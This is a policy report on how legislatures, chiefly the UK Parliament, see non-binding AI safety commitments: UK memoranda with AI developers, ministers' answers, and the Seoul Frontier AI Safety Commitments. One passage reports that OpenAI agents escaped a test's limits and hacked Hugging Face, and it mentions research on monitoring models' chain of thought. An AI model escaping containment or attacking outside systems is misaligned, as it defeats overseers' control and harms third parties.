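# Legislative scrutiny of non-binding government commitments on AI safety before adoption

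## Non-binding commitments and what a legislature can do with them

Governments make many of their commitments on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in texts that carry political weight but no legal force. They sign some with other governments and some with the companies that develop AI systems. In other cases, the companies make their own promises and a government announces them. Legislatures vote on bills and, in many countries, examine treaties before they take effect. But they usually see a non-binding text only after ministers have signed it, if they see it at all.

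Whether legislators should see the draft of a non-binding text on AI safety before a government adopts it depends partly on what kind of text it is and why the government chose that form, and partly on what legislators could do with the draft. Adoption here means the moment a government signs or publicly endorses a text. To deposit a text is to give it to the legislature so that members or a committee can examine it, and prior deposit means handing over the draft before adoption. Notification means telling the legislature after adoption.

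### How a treaty differs from a non-binding instrument

A non-binding instrument is a written text in which a government states commitments that the parties do not intend to be legally enforceable. It can look much like a treaty. Jill Barrett, a former legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, told members of Parliament that a text is a treaty only if the parties intend it to be governed by international law and to bind them, as recorded in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The Scrutiny of International Treaties and other international agreements* (2022). The most common form of non-binding instrument is the memorandum of understanding, but Barrett avoided the term because a document with that title can turn out to be a treaty. Other labels include letters of intent, exchanges of letters and memoranda of co-operation, according to the Council of Europe's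 *Reply to the questionnaire on the practice of States and international organisations* (2024).

The International Law Commission, the UN body that develops and codifies international law, is trying to set out the distinction between binding and non-binding agreements in general terms. It took up the subject in 2023 and provisionally adopted five draft conclusions in 2026. Fife (2026), who chaired the drafting committee, presented them in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. They define a non-legally binding international agreement as one that is in writing, has states or international organisations as participants, and does not "as such" create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The drafters included "as such" because these texts may still matter legally in other ways, for instance when a court interprets an existing treaty. They added "under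 international law" because the same text can have binding effects under a participant's domestic law.

Whether a text is binding depends on what the participants intended. A growing number of texts state that intention in a clause disclaiming legal force. Under the fifth draft conclusion, such a clause is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter. Members of the Commission disagreed over whether to include any such qualifier. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the Second and Third Reports on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, saw no reason to doubt an intention that the parties had put in writing, and opposed a proposal to add the word "generally". Fife reported that others feared giving participants carte blanche, since a text might disclaim legal force in one clause and provide for the settlement of disputes in another.

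Where a text has no such clause, readers have to infer the intention from other signs. In *First report on non-legally binding international agreements*, Forteau (2024), the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, listed the signs that courts and scholars cite most often. These include the wording, the seniority of the people who concluded the text, any machinery for monitoring or settling disputes, whether the parties registered the text, and how they behaved afterwards. No sign on the list is decisive alone. Another is that the agreement did not go through the domestic procedure for concluding treaties, so a government might worry that sending a non-binding draft to parliament would make it look like a treaty. A deposit procedure separate from the treaty procedure, combined with an express clause, ought to remove most of that worry.

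Under the Commission's second draft conclusion, its work does not affect the rules or procedures that states follow when they draft and adopt such texts. The Commission has also put off some of the harder questions. Santalova, who assisted the Commission's Russian member, expects proposals on the signs of intention and on legal implications in 2027 (*The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, 2026). Governments are to discuss the Commission's latest report from 26 October 2026, according to the timetable in *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026), a page of the General Assembly's Sixth (legal) Committee.

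National practice varies and is still taking shape. In March 2022 a committee of legal advisers at the Council of Europe circulated a questionnaire on how states and international organisations handle non-binding texts. The replies became public in December 2024, and the Council of Europe now lists replies from 40 states and four organisations, including the United States, Japan and NATO. Forteau (2025) drew on them in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* and noted that some states were adopting national guidelines. In 2022 Switzerland told the UN General Assembly's legal committee that how these texts are handled matters for democracy as well as for the rule of law.

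### Why governments choose a text without legal force

Barrett gave the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee a range of reasons for choosing a non-binding instrument over a treaty, "some of them better than others". A matter may be too routine or too short-lived to justify a treaty. It may be important but confidential, as with defence or security. The parties may want a framework for cooperation without needing to bind each other. If they expect to revise a text often, particularly for technical reasons, a non-binding instrument is much easier to update. This is an attraction in AI, where the systems under discussion can change within months. The parties also don't have to wait for ratification, the formal act by which a state consents to a treaty that it has already signed. Domestic law sometimes favours a treaty, because ministers may hold a power to make regulations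 that they can use only to implement one.

Barrett acknowledged that governments also choose the non-binding form to avoid parliamentary procedure. She thought this defensible where there was genuine urgency and bad where ministers simply wanted to escape scrutiny. A foreign government that does not want to go through its own parliament can also insist on a non-binding text, and Britain may have to accept that or go without the deal. Oyarzábal had a similar concern about countries where treaties need the approval of congress. He warned that if the parties' later conduct could turn a non-binding agreement into a treaty, governments could use this route to avoid seeking that approval.

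It is hard to tell from outside whether a government withheld a draft because the matter was urgent, because it was confidential, or to avoid scrutiny, since in each case legislators see the text only after it is signed.

Barrett said that when she asked officials whether they intended a text to be legally binding, they often did not know. Negotiators sometimes deliberately leave that question until the end. In such cases, a rule that set different parliamentary procedures for treaties and non-binding instruments would be awkward to apply, because nobody could say which procedure the draft should follow until it was almost finished.

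### What follows from signing

Forteau had no doubt that the parties to a non-binding instrument may revoke it at any time, although he asked whether the principle of good faith might prevent them from doing so arbitrarily. International law does not oblige them to publish the instrument, and he thought a duty to publish would endanger informal cooperation in sensitive areas.

Signing a non-binding commitment still has consequences. Once a minister has promised to share research on AI safety or to help pay for a joint testing programme, departments assign staff and money to the task, and partners plan around the promise. A government that drops the commitment breaks no law but loses credibility, and it loses more if others have already done their part.

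Non-binding texts can also shape later law. Barrett's examples included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which preceded a large body of binding human rights treaties. Forteau records the Netherlands as saying that such texts produce no legal effects by themselves but can prepare the ground for a binding instrument or guide the interpretation of an existing one. Non-binding texts may also come before domestic courts. In France, people can challenge some non-binding official documents, such as guidelines, before an administrative court if the documents are likely to have notable effects on their rights or situation.

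The extent of non-binding agreements' legal effects is disputed. Santalova reports that some members of the Commission found it paradoxical that such agreements could have legal implications, while others replied that they do not exist in a legal vacuum. Members were even more wary of applying estoppel, the doctrine that can stop a state from going back on a position on which others have relied. Oyarzábal, who had earlier praised non-binding agreements, acknowledged that they can have indirect effects. He wanted the Commission to address those effects but keep to established law.

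The budgetary and political effects probably matter more to a legislature than these finer points. If ministers later introduce a bill modelled on a text they have signed, legislators will debate it after the government has told its partners, or an AI company, what it intends to do.

### Who promises what to whom

AI safety commitments come in three kinds, and the case for depositing a draft is not the same for each.

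In a government-to-government commitment, states make promises to each other, for instance in a declaration at an AI summit. The International Law Commission's draft conclusions cover these commitments, as well as agreements made by government bodies and agencies, such as a memorandum between two countries' public AI testing institutes. Legislators can comment on a draft commitment, but neither they nor their ministers can change it without the other side's agreement. If the text has many signatories, a change requested in the last week may have little chance of being accepted.

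In a government-developer commitment, a government and a company make promises to each other, as in the UK government's memoranda of understanding with AI developers. The Commission's work does not cover such commitments. Fife explained that the drafters left out the phrase "other entities" because readers might take it to include private ones, which are outside the topic. Whether a promise to a company has legal force is thus mainly a question of domestic law. Legislators would also look for different things in the draft, namely what access, data or public money the company stands to receive and what it offers in return. The company may have commercial reasons for keeping the draft private.

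A voluntary commitment is a promise by an AI developer that no law requires. Governments often announce these commitments, as with the White House commitments of 2023 and the commitments on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) that companies made at Seoul in 2024. The government may promise little or nothing itself, so adoption here means its public endorsement of the companies' promises. Prior deposit suits these commitments least well, because the draft belongs partly to the companies. But ministers may cite the promises as a reason not to legislate yet, and a legislature has a direct interest in that judgement.

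### Six roles for a legislature

Barrett divided treaty-making into stages. Negotiators agree a text and may initial it, and then a minister or ambassador signs it. Many treaties are then ratified before they enter into force. The interval between signature and ratification gives a legislature time to act. In Britain, for example, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 (the CRaG Act) requires ministers to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it.

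A non-binding instrument is not ratified, so there is no interval between signature and ratification in which Parliament can examine it. Legislators who want to comment while the wording can still change must do so before ministers sign, and the obvious time is once negotiators have settled the text. This is earlier than the CRaG Act requires for treaties. Ministers can fairly ask why a non-binding text should go to Parliament sooner than a binding one, and the reason is that Parliament has no later chance to comment before the government commits itself.

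Legislatures can play six roles, which differ in when they receive the text and in what power they have over it.

| Role | When the legislature receives the text | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publication after adoption | When the public does | Debate the text and question ministers |
| Notification after adoption | After adoption, through a formal channel | The same, with a record of what the government has adopted |
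| Prior deposit | In draft, before adoption | Examine the draft and comment; ministers may go ahead regardless |
| Consultation | In draft, before adoption | Give a formal opinion that ministers must hear but need not follow |
| Scrutiny reserve | In draft, before adoption | Delay agreement, because ministers should wait until a committee has finished |
| Approval | Before the government commits itself or the text takes effect | Refuse, and so stop the government from going ahead |

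Notification is more useful than its low place in the table suggests, because a government that doesn't have to publish an instrument could otherwise keep its existence secret. The US Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 (the Case Act) requires the executive to notify Congress of international agreements and, since 2023, of some non-binding instruments. The value of prior deposit depends on how many days members have with the draft and whether anyone in government must answer them, so it may achieve very little if the draft arrives the evening before signing. A scrutiny reserve deals with the timing but gives no veto, and most such rules would need an exception for emergencies.

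A government can deposit a draft with a committee in confidence instead of publishing it. This partly addresses the concern about sensitive negotiations, but members who read the draft then cannot freely consult outside experts or explain their objections in public.

A government can withdraw from a non-binding commitment, unlike a treaty, without breaking the law, so legislators who object after adoption can still press ministers to renegotiate or pull out. They can also refuse any money the commitment needs. But a declaration that dozens of governments have endorsed is harder to reopen than an agreement with one company, and in either case ministers would have to disown something they had just signed.

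## The UK government's memoranda with AI developers

By March 2026 the British government had signed AI-related memoranda of understanding with five companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic. Kanishka Narayan, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), listed them on 18 March in reply to a written parliamentary question. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) republishes the exchange. The member had asked how many of DSIT's AI memoranda and service agreements since July 2024 were with companies headquartered in the UK. Narayan did not give a number, but replied that all five firms had "significant office presence or headquarters" there.

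The five memoranda date from 2025, though the count depends on which agreements one includes. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* counted the OpenAI agreement as the year's third major technology partnership, after those with Anthropic and Google Cloud. That count left out NVIDIA and Cohere, while Narayan's list leaves out Google Cloud.

Two of the five memoranda contain little or nothing firm on safety. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025), signed and published on 9 June, concerns telecommunications research, and nothing in it concerns frontier AI safety. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, intends to give a group of British universities tools, computing infrastructure and training for work on 6G networks. The two sides left resource commitments and timelines to later agreements, so a committee that examined the draft would not have learned what the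 project would cost.

Cohere is a Canadian AI developer. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 16 June, covers public services, talent, AI security and defence. The work on AI security "may include" research with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. On defence, the two sides will exchange good practice, which might extend to "informing the development of policy positions". The memorandum does not specify whose positions these are or how far Cohere would help to shape them.

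### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February 2025, and the government published it the next day. It mainly concerns how people access government information and services online. Only one bullet point covers safety. Under it, DSIT and Anthropic will continue an existing research collaboration through AISI to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and to reduce those risks. The two sides also intend to explore scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI and support for start-ups. Anthropic's Economic Index, data on how people use its models, is to inform policy on AI and the economy. AISI had until recently been the AI Safety Institute, and Meyer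 (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, presented the deal alongside a move away from safety. The memorandum's text partly supports that reading, since it adds nothing to the institute's work.

The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) covers more of government. Under it, DSIT and OpenAI will look for uses of advanced models across departments and in private business, including in justice, defence and security, and education technology. OpenAI will also help DSIT identify ways to deliver the government's infrastructure plans, and may take part in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has chosen for data centres and related investment.

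Under one of the memorandum's four sections, OpenAI and the government are to work together to find out what advanced models can do and what security risks they pose, and to reduce those risks. This work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, safety research, and work on safeguards. The UK government's press release, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, used firmer wording, saying that the initiative "will" see OpenAI share more technical information with AISI. OpenAI (2025) described the same programme as one of several "non-binding commitments to explore". Anyone who read only the press release would have thought the government had secured more than it had.

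Google DeepMind's memorandum, published on 11 December 2025, is the most detailed of the three and the only one with "security" in its title. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, signed it with Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company undertakes to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It will exchange more information with the institute on frontier capabilities and their effects, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. The two will do joint research on safety, security and the resilience of society, and the company will also work with the government on using AI to find and fix cyber threats.

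The growth and public service provisions are also more specific than before. British scientists will receive priority access to named research tools, including AlphaGenome and WeatherNext. Google DeepMind will seek to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum, and with Google Cloud it will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer to departments. What the government provides in return is harder to identify. It will help launch automated laboratories and work with the company to decide which scientific datasets to prepare for AI, but the text contains no promise of money or a contract. The company gains closer contact with departments that might later become customers.

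The AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a second memorandum with Google DeepMind at the same time, this one confined to research. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and two initial topics. These are how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and AI's impact on economic activity. Narayan's list of March 2026 names companies, not documents, so a member who relied on it would not have known that there were two agreements with Google DeepMind, both of which a committee interested in safety would have wanted.

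None of the three main texts requires a company to let AISI test a model before release or to report an incident, and none sets out what happens if the institute finds a serious danger. Only the Google DeepMind text provides for access to frontier models, and it does not define "priority" access. Testing does take place, as ministers later told Parliament, but under arrangements that these documents mention without describing.

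### The clauses that deny legal effect

Each of the three memoranda is, in almost identical wording, "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to" binding agreements. Their effect is a matter for domestic law, but either side would struggle to claim later that it had thought the promises enforceable. The reference to binding agreements preserves any existing contract and, in the Google DeepMind memorandum, any future one.

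The Anthropic and OpenAI texts also state that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which presumably means that signing does not limit what the government can later decide to buy. Neither text has an end date or a clause on data or money.

Google DeepMind's memorandum, by comparison, has a full page of general terms. Participation will neither help nor harm the company in any competition for public contracts. The memorandum contains no financial commitments, and neither side has to pursue a commercial agreement. The parties may not process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, but the published version does not give that date.

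Valuable work has still followed these memoranda. Anthropic announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, and presented this as building on the February memorandum. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* described a plan to run the company's models on computing power in Britain as following the July 2025 memorandum. Both companies linked later projects to memoranda with no legal force, though neither announcement shows that signing gave the company an advantage over its competitors. A legislator who waited for a binding contract before asking questions would have started scrutinising these projects late.

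### What Parliament saw of the OpenAI memorandum

Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords in December 2025 that ministers had met OpenAI six times between January and June that year to discuss support for businesses, public services and AI policy. Her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025), responded to a question about platform safety and did not indicate whether the memorandum had come up. On 15 July, six days before the signing, another minister, Feryal Clark, answered a question about progress with Anthropic. Her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes DSIT as working with Anthropic "and other frontier AI companies" through its Sovereign AI Unit.

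The first parliamentary comment on the government's memorandum with OpenAI came from Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in remarks to the press reported in Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal*. The earliest known written question to cite the memorandum is in Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI: Data Protection* (2025).

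| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Kyle and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sign the memorandum |
| 21 July | The government publishes the text and a press release |
| Same week | Onwurah criticises the text in the press |
| 29 August | A member asks how the government will protect public data under the memorandum |
| 17 September | Narayan answers |

The government published the full text of the memorandum on the day it was signed, which is to its credit because it had no duty to lay such a document before Parliament. However, members had no opportunity to influence the wording, and 58 days passed before a minister answered a written question about the memorandum.

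No known record shows that either House, or a committee, received a draft or a statement beforehand. The press release, the published text and the later written answers mention neither. There may have been a confidential briefing, or a statement recorded elsewhere. But Onwurah first responded in public by asking for assurances on points that a draft or a briefing could have settled, which suggests that her committee had not had the chance to raise them in private.

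Ministers have used a more formal channel for other non-binding cooperation on AI. UK Parliament records show that in April 2024 they made a written statement to both Houses on how the British and American AI safety institutes would work together. A written statement puts an agreement on the parliamentary record without requiring a debate. DSIT could easily have made one about its memorandum with OpenAI, before or on the day of signing, although a statement alone would not have given members the draft.

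Governments outside Britain and the United States have signed similar texts. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* reported that Canada and the UK each signed a memorandum with Cohere in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a further memorandum with the company on 19 August, covering the country's AI industry and the government's own AI services. Two ministers signed that agreement, which BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* described as non-binding. On 1 April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Anthropic, linked to a national plan whose goals include keeping Australians safe. It is unclear whether the Canadian or Australian parliament saw any of these texts, or heard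 about them from ministers, before they were signed.

### "Very thin on detail"

Onwurah wanted to know what public data OpenAI would be able to use for training under its memorandum with the government, and sought an assurance that the data would stay in the UK and under British data protection law. She also referred to earlier failures in public procurement, including the Horizon scandal, which arose from a faulty Post Office computer system. The trade publication Computing pointed out that the agreement contained no performance measures for judging its success. Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove feared that OpenAI would gain access to public data of great commercial value.

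DSIT replied that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets, and that any later decisions, including on procurement, would have to follow the usual processes. The memorandum is consistent with the first part of this reply because it grants no access to data. But it does not rule out access either, so readers in July 2025 had to rely on a spokesperson's assurance. A sentence in the memorandum stating that the partnership gave no such access would have answered Onwurah's question in advance.

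The second part of the reply addressed only some of the concerns about procurement. Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, described the government's separate agreement with Google Cloud, which a government source told *The Guardian* had not gone to public tender because no money was changing hands. Procurement law applies when a department buys something, but Kirkwood was concerned about the earlier stage, when a company offers free training and public institutions come to depend on its technology. By the time there is a contract to award, a competitor may have little chance. She also suggested that the OpenAI deal could let the company direct the UK's AI strategy. The text of the deal does not support that, since it provides for joint exploration and gives OpenAI no say over policy.

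Google DeepMind's memorandum, five months later, explicitly addressed data, money and advantage in procurement, three of the subjects that critics had raised about OpenAI. The criticism may have contributed to the change, but it may equally have come from Google's lawyers or from officials who had learned to draft more carefully. The memorandum shows that a government can include such assurances in a non-binding agreement without losing the deal.

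### What ministers disclosed afterwards

The question of 29 August 2025 was about the steps DSIT was taking to safeguard public data when working with a commercial company. Narayan answered that the OpenAI memorandum was voluntary, did not grant access to public data and did not commit the government to any spending. He then described general data protection law and the powers of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, but did not name any safeguard specific to the partnership. His statements on data and spending were useful because they put on the parliamentary record two limits that are not in the memorandum.

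In October, a member asked whether the facilities storing OpenAI's data in Britain would face routine government security audits. Narayan gave a similar kind of answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI: Data Centres* (2025). He said that data centres had counted as critical national infrastructure since September 2024 and that the government expected to regulate the whole sector through a cyber security bill.

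The House of Lords was quicker to question the Google DeepMind agreement. A peer asked about its governance, safety evaluation and transparency on 11 December 2025, the day it was published. Baroness Lloyd's answer of 29 December, in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), was one of the more informative. Although the memorandum refers to joint work in support of automated laboratories, she explained that the laboratory announced alongside it was the company's own project, which the government would neither fund nor operate. On safety evaluation, she referred to existing law and departmental procedures but did not describe any test that a Google DeepMind model would have to pass.

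Another question followed on 9 February 2026, about whether the government had fully implemented the memorandum, how it would oversee access to AI datasets, who would do so, and how it would document the process. Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026) has Baroness Lloyd's reply of 25 February. She said implementation was under way but "still in its early phases for many commitments", including datasets. She named no overseer and described no process. Neither may have existed yet. If so, the government had signed a text on preparing scientific datasets for AI before deciding who would supervise access to them, and she should have said so.

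In March 2026 a member asked whether DSIT had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), neither confirmed nor denied this and referred the member to the texts on GOV.UK. A "no" would have been more accurate. The Google DeepMind memorandum contains some checkable promises, such as access to named tools, but no targets or deadlines for delivering them, and the other two memoranda are vaguer.

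The same answer included the most significant disclosure about safety. Narayan told the member that AISI helps to find vulnerabilities in developers' models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had each addressed dozens of them before release. This is evidence that the collaboration is useful and that companies will act on an institute's findings without a legal duty to do so. However, members cannot readily test the claim, because he did not name the models, say how serious the flaws were or identify any that the companies had left unresolved. He gave no equivalent information for Google DeepMind.

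He also said that Anthropic was already developing the GOV.UK assistant and that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice. Within days, however, UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported DSIT's reply to a freedom of information request from Valliance, an AI consultancy. DSIT confirmed that it had "not undertaken any trials" under the OpenAI memorandum in the seven months since its announcement. The two accounts can both be true, because the reply covered only one department and research with AISI need not involve a trial. Still, Valliance, which had an interest in selling AI services, had obtained a clearer statement of progress than members of Parliament had.

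Narayan's answer on competition, given on 24 March, was even more general. He was asked what assessment the government had made of concentrating its partnerships among a few large American companies. He called the memoranda "a framework for voluntary collaboration", pointed to a £500 million fund for British AI companies, and said that existing competition and procurement rules applied to the partnerships, but he did not mention an assessment. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

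Members mostly learned from the answers what the agreements did not do. OpenAI had no right to public data, the memorandum committed no spending, and the government was not paying for Google DeepMind's laboratory. Members learned much less about oversight, targets or results, perhaps partly because the work was at an early stage. Ministers may also have had commercial or security reasons not to describe model vulnerabilities in public. A committee could have pressed them further in a hearing, or taken sensitive evidence in private.

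The government's broader defence is that companies remain subject to the law whatever they sign. Narayan (2026) told Onwurah in a letter of 15 April 2026 about technology and sovereignty that companies operating in the UK are subject to laws that Parliament sets and independent regulators enforce. This is a fair answer to the concern that a memorandum places a company above the law, but it is less helpful on frontier AI safety, where the government has relied on voluntary cooperation for much of what it wants from developers.

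Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September 2026, after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked which reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether voluntary commitments from frontier AI companies were still sufficient, and whether the government was considering new statutory requirements. She requested a reply by 18 September. The OpenAI memorandum had by then been in place for over a year, and nothing in its published text required the company to tell the government about such an incident.

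## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed at Seoul

Many of the same developers had made broader promises before the British government signed its memoranda. On 21 May 2024 the United Kingdom and South Korea opened an AI summit in Seoul and announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai is Chinese, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates.

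The UK government's official page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records more companies joining up to 7 February 2025, which brought the total to 20. NVIDIA was one of the later signatories, so all five companies with British memoranda are also bound, politically if not legally, by their Seoul commitments.

### What the companies promised

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. This is a company's policy for identifying, measuring and limiting the most severe risks of its models, such as help with making biological weapons. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI governance documents, reproduces the text that the first 16 companies agreed to.

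Under the central commitments, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It then sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explains how it chose them and gives specific examples of situations that would cross them. It also describes the safeguards that will keep risks within those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply safeguards that keep the risks below the thresholds. This last commitment is stronger than any in the British memoranda of 2025.

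The company makes its own judgement at almost every step. It chooses its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". It may continue developing a model only if it judges that the remaining risks would stay below those thresholds. It must be open about how it is carrying out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. In those cases it should still share more with trusted actors, including its home government.

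Under the commitments, a company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. The British government was therefore not the home government of any of the 16 companies, unless London-based Google DeepMind is counted separately from its American parent. South Korea's government was the home government of Naver and Samsung. The commitments give legislatures no role, although a parliament could presumably ask its own government what a company had shared.

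The introduction to the text also states that the companies' approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. A company does not need anyone's consent to change its approach, but it will explain why in a public update.

### Who adopted the commitments and the summit declarations

Companies made the commitments, the British and Korean governments announced them, and no legislature was a party. In its press release, the British government claimed some of the credit for both countries by describing them as having "secured" the commitments. The Korean minister, Lee Jong Ho, welcomed the commitments and said he expected companies to put effective safety measures in place.

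Governments adopted texts of their own at the same summit, and had done so at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier.

| Text | Date | Who adopted it | Statement to the House of Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | 9 November 2023 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | 23 May 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration and its annex on safety science | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the European Union | 23 May 2024 |
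| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers from a wider group of countries | 23 May 2024 |

At Bletchley the governments agreed on general aims, including that AI should be safe and "human-centric". The Seoul Declaration, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) republishes, was mainly about international cooperation. The ministers' statement was more specific, with governments agreeing to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* set out the ambition of developing proposals for discussion before the French summit. The companies were due to publish their own thresholds before the same summit.

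Britain and the United States joined the Seoul Declaration but refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. Governments issued another declaration at New Delhi in 2026. Britain's refusal in Paris was also a policy decision, and ministers needed no parliamentary approval for it. A deposit procedure that covered only the drafts ministers intended to sign would not show members those the government had decided to reject.

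### What the House of Commons heard, and when

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, made a statement about the Bletchley summit a week after it ended (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). Before the Seoul summit, a member asked whether ministers would attend, and Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, replied on 26 April 2024 that Donelan would (reproduced by Parallel Parliament). The question was only about attendance, so his answer did not indicate what the companies might promise.

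Donelan said on the day of the announcement that the summits would help form domestic legislation, according to LBC's *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says* (2024). If so, Parliament had an interest in how the commitments were worded.

Bhatti made a statement to the Commons on 23 May, two days after the announcement. The UK Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that opposition members received an advance copy of his statement, which let them prepare questions, but the companies had already agreed by then. Bhatti described the thresholds fairly and said that companies would take input in defining them. He did not mention that the companies could later change their approaches.

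Chris Bryant, for the Labour opposition, asked what legal force the governments' shared thresholds would have in the UK, and whether developers were still "marking their own homework". Bhatti confirmed that the agreements were voluntary and said the government would legislate "when the time is right". Bryant also asked whether companies had shared models with the government's AI Safety Institute before deploying them, as they had promised at Bletchley. Bhatti had already told the House that the institute had carried out its first pre-deployment tests, but in his reply he did not say which companies had cooperated.

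Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three had yet to give the institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked the technology department about this for *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". A committee that had seen the draft commitments could have asked why the companies should be trusted to keep new promises before they had shown that they had kept the first ones.

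The two-day delay was short, and ministers had good reason to wait until the summit was over before reporting on it. But a general election was approaching, which left little time for a committee to question ministers about the commitments. The deputy speaker told members during the debate that this was his last session in the chair for that Parliament.

### How far the companies kept their promises

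Twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025, three months after the deadline, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists the same number. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one. The number of companies with a published framework was still 12 in March 2026.

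*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six of the missing companies: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. IBM and Samsung, which are neither on that list nor among the 12, would be the other two. Not all the existing frameworks resulted from the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its own later that year.

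Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, graded each of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them by how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving firm wording ("we will") a higher score than discretionary wording ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

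The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Of the other two companies with British memoranda, Google DeepMind scored 20% and NVIDIA 16%. A company could have scored 51% by copying the best provision that any of the 12 had already adopted on each criterion.

The companies had agreed at Seoul that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold had been breached, yet every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The commitments also call for specific examples of intolerable risk, but only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. Nine of the 12 companies scored at least 50% on how they decide whether to proceed with a model, although most retained discretion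 over serious steps such as pausing development.

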